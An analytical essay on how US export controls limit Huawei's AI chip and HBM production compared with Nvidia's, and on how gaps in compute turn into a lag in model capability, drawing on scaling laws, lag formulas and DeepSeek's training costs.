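Only about one chip in six uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rest use foreign HBM from a stockpile that exists largely because the American government announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. SemiAnalysis found that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in the interval, more than half of the 13 million in the stockpile. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026.

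Huawei has adapted to scarce HBM by using slower memory in the 950PR and keeping its HBM for the 950DT. A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes the answer piece by piece, fetching stored values from memory each time. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage, where slow memory does less harm. SemiAnalysis had considered such memory unsuitable for large-scale use of leading models, and predicted that Huawei could not make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Its estimate that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips was close to Epoch's later figure, but it underestimated how much Huawei could do without Chinese HBM.

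Epoch's figures for the 950DT may be too high for 2026. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu said the company was still testing 950DT systems and would supply them in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* (2026). Downing reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026), that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. If every 950DT is delayed until 2027, Huawei's output for 2026 falls to about 710,000 H100e, or 3 percent of Nvidia's.

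### Why the share could fall to 1 percent

Epoch estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it could produce just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 percent of the nearly 100 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia. The estimate uses SemiAnalysis' forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of this in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, plus a tenth as much from XMC. It also assumes that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months.

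The figures of almost 4 percent and 1 percent count different chips, so the drop between them is not a forecast that Huawei's output will collapse. The first includes chips with memory from every source, and the second only those with Chinese HBM. Chips with Chinese HBM come to about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, and that share doubles by 2028. Huawei's total share would fall to 1 percent only if it gave up both smuggled HBM and the slower memory in the 950PR. Its published plans through 2029 do not include more chips with slow memory, but Huawei could change them if HBM stays scarce.

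By Epoch's median estimates, a large expansion of Chinese memory production would only halve Nvidia's lead over Huawei in compute between 2026 and 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 to 1. By 2028, the memory gap shrinks to 11 to 1, but Nvidia's faster chips get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, which leaves a combined gap of about 100 to 1.

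Smuggling HBM would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia, for the same reason. Epoch considered a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei would then have about as much HBM as Nvidia but would produce only 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's total, because its chips would still have a ninth as much compute per gigabyte as Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch considers implausible.

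Extra high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help more with running models. With only Chinese HBM, the chips Huawei ships in 2028 would have 3.2 percent of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, they would have about a third.

At its annual conference on 17 September, Huawei said that the Ascend 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The chip is twice as fast as the 950, according to 李's *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (2026). Huawei's new system built around the 960 holds 4,096 chips and up to a petabyte of HBM, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). That is up to about 250 gigabytes per chip, compared with at most 144 for the 950DT. When HBM supply limits how many chips Huawei can make, doubling each chip's speed while adding about 70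 percent more memory raises total computing power by only about 15 percent. Huawei could increase the total further by selling a version with less memory.

### How McGuire's forecast compares

McGuire reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 with a simpler method. He assumed a number of chips for each year and multiplied it by their speed, without modeling memory supply. His aggressive case doubled the numbers in his median case.

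| Forecast | Huawei chips, 2025 | Huawei chips, 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | about 4% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

McGuire described the aggressive case for 2025, 800,000 Huawei chips, as twice the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. The aggressive case turned out to be about right, and the US Commerce Department's forecast of 200,000 was much too low. American officials and analysts have tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei can make, so forecasts for 2028 deserve some caution. But McGuire's main conclusion still holds, because even doubling Huawei's output changes it as a percentage of Nvidia's by only a couple of points.

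McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 2 to 4 million chips in 2027 and that Nvidia's production would rise by 50 percent. On these assumptions, Huawei's share falls to between 1 and 2 percent, mainly because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. He calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's compute.

Epoch and McGuire also agree that Nvidia's best chip will be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Their agreement is weak confirmation because both relied on the two companies' published plans, and the estimate is already out of date because Huawei's 960DT arrived early. Nvidia's Rubin performs 35 million billion calculations a second with 4-bit numbers and the 960DT performs 4 million billion, so Nvidia's best chip should be closer to nine times as fast for much of 2027.

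### Many weak chips or a few strong ones

Huang told Patel that China could connect four or ten times as many weak chips, because AI work can run on many chips at once and energy there is practically free. Cheap electricity would help China run those chips, but Huang's argument depends on China having enough of them. To equal Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei would need about 46 million Ascend 950s, roughly 30 times as many chips as it makes.

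ChinaTalk replied to Huang on his own terms by imagining two countries that each have 2 million H100e. Nvidiana has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best, which are concentrated in a few data centres. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million chips, but nearly 6.5 million are old or weak, and the 50,000 that are among the best are scattered. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana can train and serve the next generation of leading models, for reasons that a total in H100e doesn't show.

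One reason is numerical precision. Blackwell chips, unlike older ones, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which are coarser than the 8-bit numbers behind most H100e counts but good enough for much AI work. This roughly doubles their speed. Slow memory is another reason, and the last is network bandwidth. When engineers divide a model among more chips, the chips must exchange more data over links that are much slower than their internal memory. Beyond some point, adding chips mostly increases the time they spend waiting for data. Eight B200s can read a total of 64 terabytes per second from memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes per second over the network.

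The comparison is somewhat unfair to Huawei. Most of the chips in Huaweiopolis are Nvidia H20s and older or general-purpose hardware, which Huawei would not use to build a large training cluster. The objection about precision is also weaker now, because the Ascend 950 can use 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, unlike the 910C.

Huawei competes best in networking. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips at very high speed, but each chip's connection is nine times slower when data leaves the rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 chips across 16 racks at a lower but uniform speed, and the company has designed a successor for 8,192. Epoch points out that at that size Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so performance depends on how well its software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements that would show how well this works.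 The largest version of the successor it has shown publicly, in July 2026, had 1,024 chips, according to 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展*.

Huawei does publish favourable results of its own. It says communication takes up more than 40 percent of training time in ordinary clusters of 100,000 chips. According to 李, Huawei claims that the new design raises the share of theoretical computing power that such a cluster uses from 20 to 35 percent. At the same conference, Huawei presented a simulation showing a larger improvement, by a factor of 2.75 (财经网). Neither figure comes with results from a customer's training run.

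There is better evidence that large Chinese clusters can train models. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) found this feasible given the model's size and training data, and estimated that the final run took about 33 days. LongCat is much weaker than the leading models, and Meituan has not disclosed how efficiently the cluster ran. Even so, LongCat counts against ChinaTalk's suggestion that slow connections could stop training from working at all.

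Cunningham also estimated that replacing one of Nvidia's GB300s, a recent Blackwell chip, takes about two Ascends for memory, three to five for running models, and eight to ten for training a leading model. The 950DT uses about as much energy as the GB300 for each piece of text it generates, so inference on Huawei's newest chips does not depend on cheap electricity. Cunningham estimates that the main training run for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, would take 49 days on 50,000 950DTs, compared with about five on the same number of GB300s.

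Price narrows the gap further. A 950DT at $20,000 would supply as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000, although the B300 would still supply 3.4 times as much arithmetic. However, Epoch assumed the $20,000 price, and 罗 cites a Reuters report that quotes for the 950DT have since risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months, largely because of the cost of HBM. If $20,000 was the starting price, such an increase would put Huawei 17 to 33 percent behind Nvidia on bandwidth per dollar.

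Whether Huawei makes enough chips therefore depends on what China wants them for. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class, available for most of a year, could support all the development of a model like K3, including experiments. The 320,000 950DTs in Epoch's estimate would be enough for three to six such projects, if nobody used them to serve customers. Huawei is planning for larger projects. In an exchange published by 界面新闻, its chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, told reporters that China would have six or seven frontier laboratories within two years, and that Huawei had designed systems of 256,000 chips with their models in mind. Six such systems would take all the chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

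Huawei has so far spread its chips widely. AsiaOne reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to over 370 customers. Each system has 384 chips, so the average is only about 1,000 chips per customer, though some customers certainly have far more.

### Other Chinese chipmakers

The market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to 腾讯科技. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million and Chinese companies 1.65 million. Huawei shipped 812,000, Alibaba's T-Head 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the specialist chip company Cambricon about 116,000 each. Cunningham puts Cambricon's total higher, at 142,000, and also counts about 52,000 chips that Iluvatar CoreX had delivered by mid-year and more than 10,000 from Biren.

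These companies make half of China's AI chips but a much smaller share of its compute, because most of their chips are slower than Huawei's. Epoch assumes that Huawei produces 80 percent of domestic compute. If that share holds in 2026, all Chinese makers together will produce about 1.1 million H100e, just under 5 percent of Nvidia's output. Adding the smaller companies does not narrow the national gap, since the United States also has suppliers besides Nvidia. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter alone were nearly twice that amount.

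A laboratory cannot easily combine chips from several makers to train one model, because the chips use different software and connections. Chips from smaller suppliers are more useful for experiments and for serving customers, which would free Huawei's Ascend chips for large training runs. But these suppliers compete with Huawei for the same high-bandwidth memory and factory space.

### Does denial speed up China's chip industry?

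Critics of the controls argue that China's small output today matters less than the industry the controls are helping to build. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) objected to the ban on Nvidia's H20 partly because it expected the ban to speed up China's efforts to become self-sufficient. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes faster adoption of Chinese equipment and products as the controls' main effect. Xu agrees that American pressure made the industry grow faster, according to OKDIARIO's *Washington tried to slow China’s chips* (2026), though as a Huawei chairman he has an interest in believing it. He told reporters in the autumn that China could not rely on a supplier that agrees to sell one day and refuses the next.

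The controls have brought Huawei customers. Xu believes that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, judging by the sales Huawei can count, but IDC had Nvidia well ahead in 2025. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its difficulties in China were helping competitors win customers and developers. Developers matter because Huawei's software, CANN, has been a serious weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. 罗 reports that DeepSeek has since released tools that let programmers write code for Nvidia and Ascend chips in the same way. Epoch thinks such work could start a cycle in which heavier use exposes faults, Huawei fixes them, and more labs switch, but it still considers CANN years behind Nvidia's software.

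Memory chips are attracting money too. CXMT's shares rose by nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance agreed to buy $7 billion of its products. The controls explain only part of this, because memory is scarce everywhere and CXMT would be prospering without them. State support also began in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips, and The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that it will total well over $150 billion by 2030. However, spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent in early 2025, even as overall investment in chips dipped.

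The claim that export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking tends to merge two policies with opposite effects. Denying China finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while denying it EUV machines and HBM limits how many of those customers Huawei can supply. Xu says supply, rather than demand, now holds Ascend back. If so, blocking another sale of Nvidia chips to China lengthens Huawei's queue and raises its prices without producing more chips this year. The higher prices can pay for new factories, so some acceleration may follow later.

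The restrictions on chipmaking tools have probably slowed China more than the extra demand has helped it. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC, if it had EUV machines. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* explains that restrictions on tools are harder to evade than those on chips because the machines are heavy, few, and difficult to install and maintain, while chips are easy to hide. But Japan and the Netherlands often adopt American rules months late or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile equipment. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

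Washington could also allow Nvidia to sell chips to China while still withholding EUV machines and HBM. Huawei's low output is therefore evidence that the controls on tools and memory work, but it does not show by itself that withholding finished chips works. It does make the decision on finished chips more important, because China cannot soon replace the chips it is denied.

Denial would make China independent of American chips this decade only if forecasts about both memory and processors were wrong. Faster growth at CXMT would not be enough, because even with as much HBM as Nvidia, Huawei would make only about a ninth as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Memory is showing signs of progress. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT has put a fifth generation of ordinary memory into mass production. TechNode's *Huawei plans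 to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a design with twice the density of data connections in the Korean companies' current chips. But China falls short in volume production, and a design is a long way from that.

China would also need much denser processors before 2030. Its engineers are still developing an EUV machine, which Epoch does not expect to be useful until after that year. Huawei's alternative is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of circuits on another to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei reports that its first phone chip made this way, in 2026, is 54 percent denser than its predecessor. Chinese companies can still buy most of the bonding machines they need, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading supplier, rose from 27 to 45 percent during 2025. But both layers have to work, which lowers the yield. In Epoch's example, about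 half of the stacks made from small phone dies would work, but only about 1 percent of those made from the largest AI dies. Huawei does not plan to use the method in an Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips with much denser layers.

The weaker claim that China will become self-reliant sooner than it would have without the controls could be true even if all these forecasts hold. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, China's monthly production of HBM wafers grows eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is at least half of what Nvidia makes in 2026, and four to six times all the compute that ChinaTalk found available to Chinese companies in early 2026. It could support a very large AI industry, though one still years behind America's in total compute. Xu does not expect supply to catch up with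 demand worldwide until about 2029, and thinks China may take somewhat longer.

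## How training compute turns into a lead: theory and its limits

Even on optimistic forecasts for Huawei, Chinese labs will have much less compute than American ones for the rest of the decade. How far behind this leaves them depends on how much capability extra chips add and how quickly developers learn to get the same results with fewer chips.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and developers measure its errors with a number called the loss. As training compute rises, loss falls in a regular pattern that researchers call a scaling law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version:

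loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Text is never fully predictable, so no amount of training compute can bring the loss below 1.7. The part of the loss above 1.7 shrinks by about 30 percent each time training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, grows tenfold.

Suppose a leader trains a model with 10^24 operations and a follower uses a twentieth as many. The formula gives losses of 1.90 and 2.02. If both then use a hundred times as much compute, the losses fall to 1.80 and 1.86. The follower still uses a twentieth of the leader's compute, but the difference in loss has halved.

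"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth", a paper by three MIT researchers, concludes that models trained on a small fixed budget will eventually perform almost as well as the best. It assumes that the leading developer's spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. The difference in loss between the two kinds of model widens for a few years and then narrows, because cheaper hardware and better algorithms keep helping both developers while extra spending reduces loss by less and less. Chinese laboratories are better placed than the paper's fixed-budget developers, since their budgets are growing too.

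Loss is a poor guide to usefulness, however, and the conclusion depends on the measure. The same three researchers and two colleagues later proved, in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), that a developer with less compute eventually catches up on any measure with a ceiling, such as a percentage score on a test, if its effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On measures without a ceiling, the gap usually persists. For example, an engineer who checks an AI agent's code every few hours cares about its success rate on tasks of that length, which cannot exceed 100 percent. An engineer who wants to hand over the longest task the agent can manage will keep gaining from larger models.

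Export controls on chips can therefore only delay a rival's progress towards a fixed threshold, such as a model that reliably helps a novice make a biological weapon, but they can preserve an advantage where more capability is always better. Huang and Patel disagreed partly over this distinction. Huang treated danger as a threshold that China can already reach, while Patel counted AI hackers, a number with no upper limit.

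These results apply to the long run, and a gap that eventually closes may widen first. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also doubted that their model would hold for reinforcement learning and for training on AI-generated text, because both change what an AI system learns, not just how well it learns.

### Compute for experiments

A scaling law describes a single training run, but most spending on research compute goes elsewhere. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6 percent of it on the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.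 Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million.

A laboratory with few chips can have enough compute for a large final training run and still fall behind, because it tests fewer ideas and at a smaller scale. DeepSeek tested the training method for its R1 model on a smaller model and older A100 chips before scaling it up, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That worked, but a small test can miss an idea that helps only in large models.

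Followers can skip some experiments by learning which ideas worked for the leaders. If this saved them a lot of compute, they should devote a bigger share of their research compute to final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share depends on a rough estimate for its Hailuo video models and drops to about 12 percent without it. Three companies are too few to show whether followers save much compute this way.

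### A formula for the lag

By these figures, OpenAI's research compute budget was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's. A ratio of 20 is therefore a reasonable example for individual labs, although the ratio between the United States and China is much smaller.

Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute. Each year, both increase their training compute by a factor of g, and better algorithms and data let both get a times as much from each unit of compute. After L years, the follower's effective compute has grown by a factor of (g × a)^L. The follower reaches the leader's starting level when that growth equals R, which gives the lag in years:

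L = ln R / ln(g × a)

With R = 20 and McGuire's growth rate of 4.2 times per year, the lag is about 25 months if efficiency never improves. If efficiency triples every year, the lag falls to about 14 months. The follower still has a twentieth of the leader's compute, but it takes less time to match any level the leader has already reached.

The formula also gives the compute ratio implied by a given lag. At the same growth rates, if Chinese models trail by seven months, they are performing as though American laboratories had about 4.4 times their compute instead of 20.

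Because the lag depends on the logarithm of R, each doubling of R adds about 3.3 months at these rates. The doubling of the gap that Rhodium Group expects from strict enforcement would therefore add no more than that. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would require an R between 13 and about 160 if it came from chips alone. Anthropic also expects to gain time by stopping distillation, which the formula leaves out.

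### Current growth rates

McGuire's figure of 4.2 is now slightly low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of 4 to 6. With g = 5 and a = 3, a ratio of 20 produces a lag of 13 months. Growth has not been smooth, however. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model.

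Growth may also slow towards the 2.5-fold annual rise in worldwide chip sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the top laboratories have grown faster than those sales by taking a rising share of the world's chips, which they cannot do forever. If g fell to 2.5 and a stayed at 3, the lag would lengthen from 13 to 18 months, because a fixed ratio of compute takes longer to make up when the whole field moves more slowly.

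The value of a is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at only 1.6 when data and model size stay the same.

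More recent estimates are higher. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) was 10 for all stages of training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

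The table applies the formula to these estimates, with g = 5.

| Efficiency gain per year (a) | Lag when R = 20 | R implied by a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 17 months | 3.4 |
| 2.8 | 14 months | 4.7 |
| 4 | 12 months | 5.7 |
| 10 | 9 months | 9.8 |
| 60 | 6 months | 28 |

The same seven-month lag could reflect a threefold or a 28-fold gap in compute. In principle, MIRI's measure suits the formula best, because the lag depends on how quickly a follower can match an existing model with less compute, including by copying it. But the figure of 60 relies on subjective weights, and Ho warns that trends drawn through a handful of models have produced estimates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

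### What could explain a short lag

If *a* is between 3 and 10, a seven-month lag implies that American laboratories have 5 to 10 times as much compute as Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's counts implied an American advantage of 5 to 1 over all the chips Chinese companies can use and 8 to 1 over those inside China. Both ratios are within that range, so a short lag need not be puzzling. It seems so only if the budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai are typical of the best-equipped Chinese laboratories.

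The American advantage in training compute may also be smaller than the advantage in total compute, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A Chinese laboratory with fewer users could put a larger share into its next model. Distillation can save compute, and a laboratory can tune its models to do well on benchmarks, which makes the measured lag shorter than the real one. Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to use. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed closed models by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI, though that is not a comparison between countries.

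Other assumptions in the formula shorten the lag it predicts. It assumes both sides' compute grows equally fast. If American training compute grew fivefold a year and Chinese training compute fourfold, with a = 3, the lag would lengthen by about a month every year. The formula also assumes improvements reach everyone at once. If American laboratories kept each year's discoveries secret for six months, the lag would be about two and a half months longer. Anthropic also describes a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up research at companies with more chips, and Ho expects this to become important within a few years.

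### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or just under two months on a cluster of 2,048. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.576 million. Turning V3 into a reasoning model took about 147,000 more chip-hours, or $295,000 at the same rent. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on an experimental version and about 80 hours on R1, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data.

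Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how commentators in both countries concluded that the controls had failed to hold back Chinese AI and that strong models did not need huge numbers of advanced chips. The evidence gives some support to the first conclusion but much less to the second.

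The published cost covered only the final training. DeepSeek's report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also assumes the chips were rented by the hour, so it does not show what a company must spend to have a cluster available. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 chips from the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. If that is right, V3's cluster used about 4 percent of those chips.

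DeepSeek also had good hardware. The October 2022 rule blocked chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept nearly all of the H100's processing power but had slower connections. Former officials told CSIS that the US government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the H800 until October 2023. V3 therefore shows what a Chinese laboratory could do with chips that a badly designed rule let it buy, and is poor evidence of what that laboratory could do under an effective rule.

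V3's efficiency was impressive but consistent with known trends. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only its most relevant parts for each piece of text, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at once. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies ordinary scaling formulas to a model of this design and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* treats DeepSeek's techniques as examples of the usual threefold annual gain in efficiency.

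R1 is harder to explain by the trend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations in all, a tenth of the speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, the similar model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Over four months, a threefold annual gain in efficiency cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.4, and a tenfold gain cuts it by 2.2. Either the estimate for o1 is too high or DeepSeek had some further advantage, such as knowing from OpenAI's example that the approach would work.

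### Who gains from efficiency

Defenders of the controls replied that efficiency helps whoever has more chips. Amodei argued that companies spend the savings on training smarter models, because greater intelligence is so valuable. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had set out the reasoning more than a year before R1. They describe two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets every developer do more with the same budget, so those with the largest budgets still reach each new capability first.

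This counters the claim that DeepSeek made compute unimportant, but it does not show that efficiency gains leave the American lead intact. In the earlier example, tripling efficiency every year cut the lag from 25 months to 14 without changing the compute ratio. Pilz and colleagues also acknowledge that smaller developers catch up where performance has a ceiling. In direct competition, such as between trading systems, even a small advantage may bring large rewards.

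Followers would gain more if they could improve efficiency faster than the leaders, but Ho doubts that they can. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, developed the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Copying is quicker than inventing, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months. But leaders copy followers too, and a lab that learns of a new method still needs months to train a model with it. Ho concludes that efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, although distillation might narrow the gap several-fold.

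Some improvements may also favour large developers because they work better at scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers and LSTMs, an older design, with increasing amounts of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs, they estimate that efficiency had improved about 3,360-fold since 2012. Most of this gain came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which save more compute in larger runs. In a run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by modern standards, all the improvements together reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20.

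Chinese laboratories already train large models with the Transformer and get its benefits, so the finding matters mainly for the value of a. If much of the measured efficiency gain comes from using an old invention at a larger scale, that part of the gain does not help a follower with the same invention match the leader's model using fewer chips. The a in the formula should then count only new improvements. If there were none, a ratio of 20 would mean a lag of 22 months even at the current growth rate of 5.

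The evidence for this is thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of what V3 uses for each piece of text, and Ho calls the extrapolation heroic. The study also ends in 2023 and did not test better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the recent progress. In the year before February 2026, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and old inventions that help only at larger scale cannot easily explain that.

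### Did scarcity make Chinese laboratories efficient and open?

Some critics argue that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to make better use of their chips and to share their models. DeepSeek is the clearest evidence for the first claim. The H800's main weakness was its slow connections to other chips, and much of V3's engineering deals with that problem. DeepSeek arranged the training so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating, which hid nearly all the delay. The controls very probably influenced that choice.

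CSIS considers DeepSeek's origins in High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading firm, an important reason for its success. Firms in that business compete to save billionths of a second, and High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the export controls began.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of how developers' activity on GitHub changed around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The test counts forks, which are copies that developers make of software projects. Weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among developers the study associates with China, and by 0.012 among those it associates with the United States. The study also compares these projects with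 unrelated software, which helps to rule out a general change in GitHub activity.

The study's weak point is how it identifies countries. It assigns every fork up to hour 17 of the day to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub records time in UTC, so unless the study converted the times, the Chinese series covers 18 hours a day and includes the working day in Europe and the morning in New York. DeepSeek also released V3 during the study period, less than five weeks after the December 2024 controls, so excitement about V3 could look like a reaction to the controls.

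Jin and colleagues also counted research papers on subjects such as model compression and efficient inference. China's output of these papers rose relative to America's after the 2022 controls, and they interpret this as a shift in emphasis. But they compared the number of papers, not the share of each country's AI research devoted to these subjects. China's total AI output was growing faster than America's, so the difference could have widened even if efficiency's share of Chinese research had stayed the same.

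The case that scarcity caused openness is weaker. The Chinese government was encouraging open, collaborative innovation in 2015, seven years before the chip controls. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that OpenAI launched ChatGPT one month after the October 2022 controls, so the surge in Chinese open models that followed could be a response to either. Later decisions suggest that competition mattered. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. By April 2026, Alibaba was showing signs of moving towards closed releases, even though the controls were still in place.

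Jin and colleagues claim only an association between the controls and these changes, which is all their data can establish. Scarcity probably directed some Chinese research towards saving compute, but how much it added to the total is unknown. Open publication also limits how much Chinese laboratories can gain on American ones by saving compute. DeepSeek published its methods, and by early 2025 American companies were already adapting them for their own much larger stocks of chips.

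## Why the compute used to run models matters

A Chinese laboratory that matched the best American model would still need chips to run its own model for every request. RAND's version of the compute-gap argument depends on this.

### Four uses of inference compute

The most familiar use of this compute is serving customers. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e can process about 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) an hour. At that rate, a company that uses a trillion tokens a year needs about 140 H100e running continuously. OpenAI disclosed about 200 customers of that size in 2025. ChinaTalk guesses that Chinese businesses use AI models about 40 percent as much as American ones do.

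A developer can also use inference compute for longer reasoning. Ten times as many reasoning steps take at least ten times as much computation. A company with more chips can therefore offer a better product than a rival with the same model, because it can let the model work on a hard problem for an hour while the rival has to stop it after a few minutes. The advantage is smaller for everyday questions, where extra reasoning adds little.

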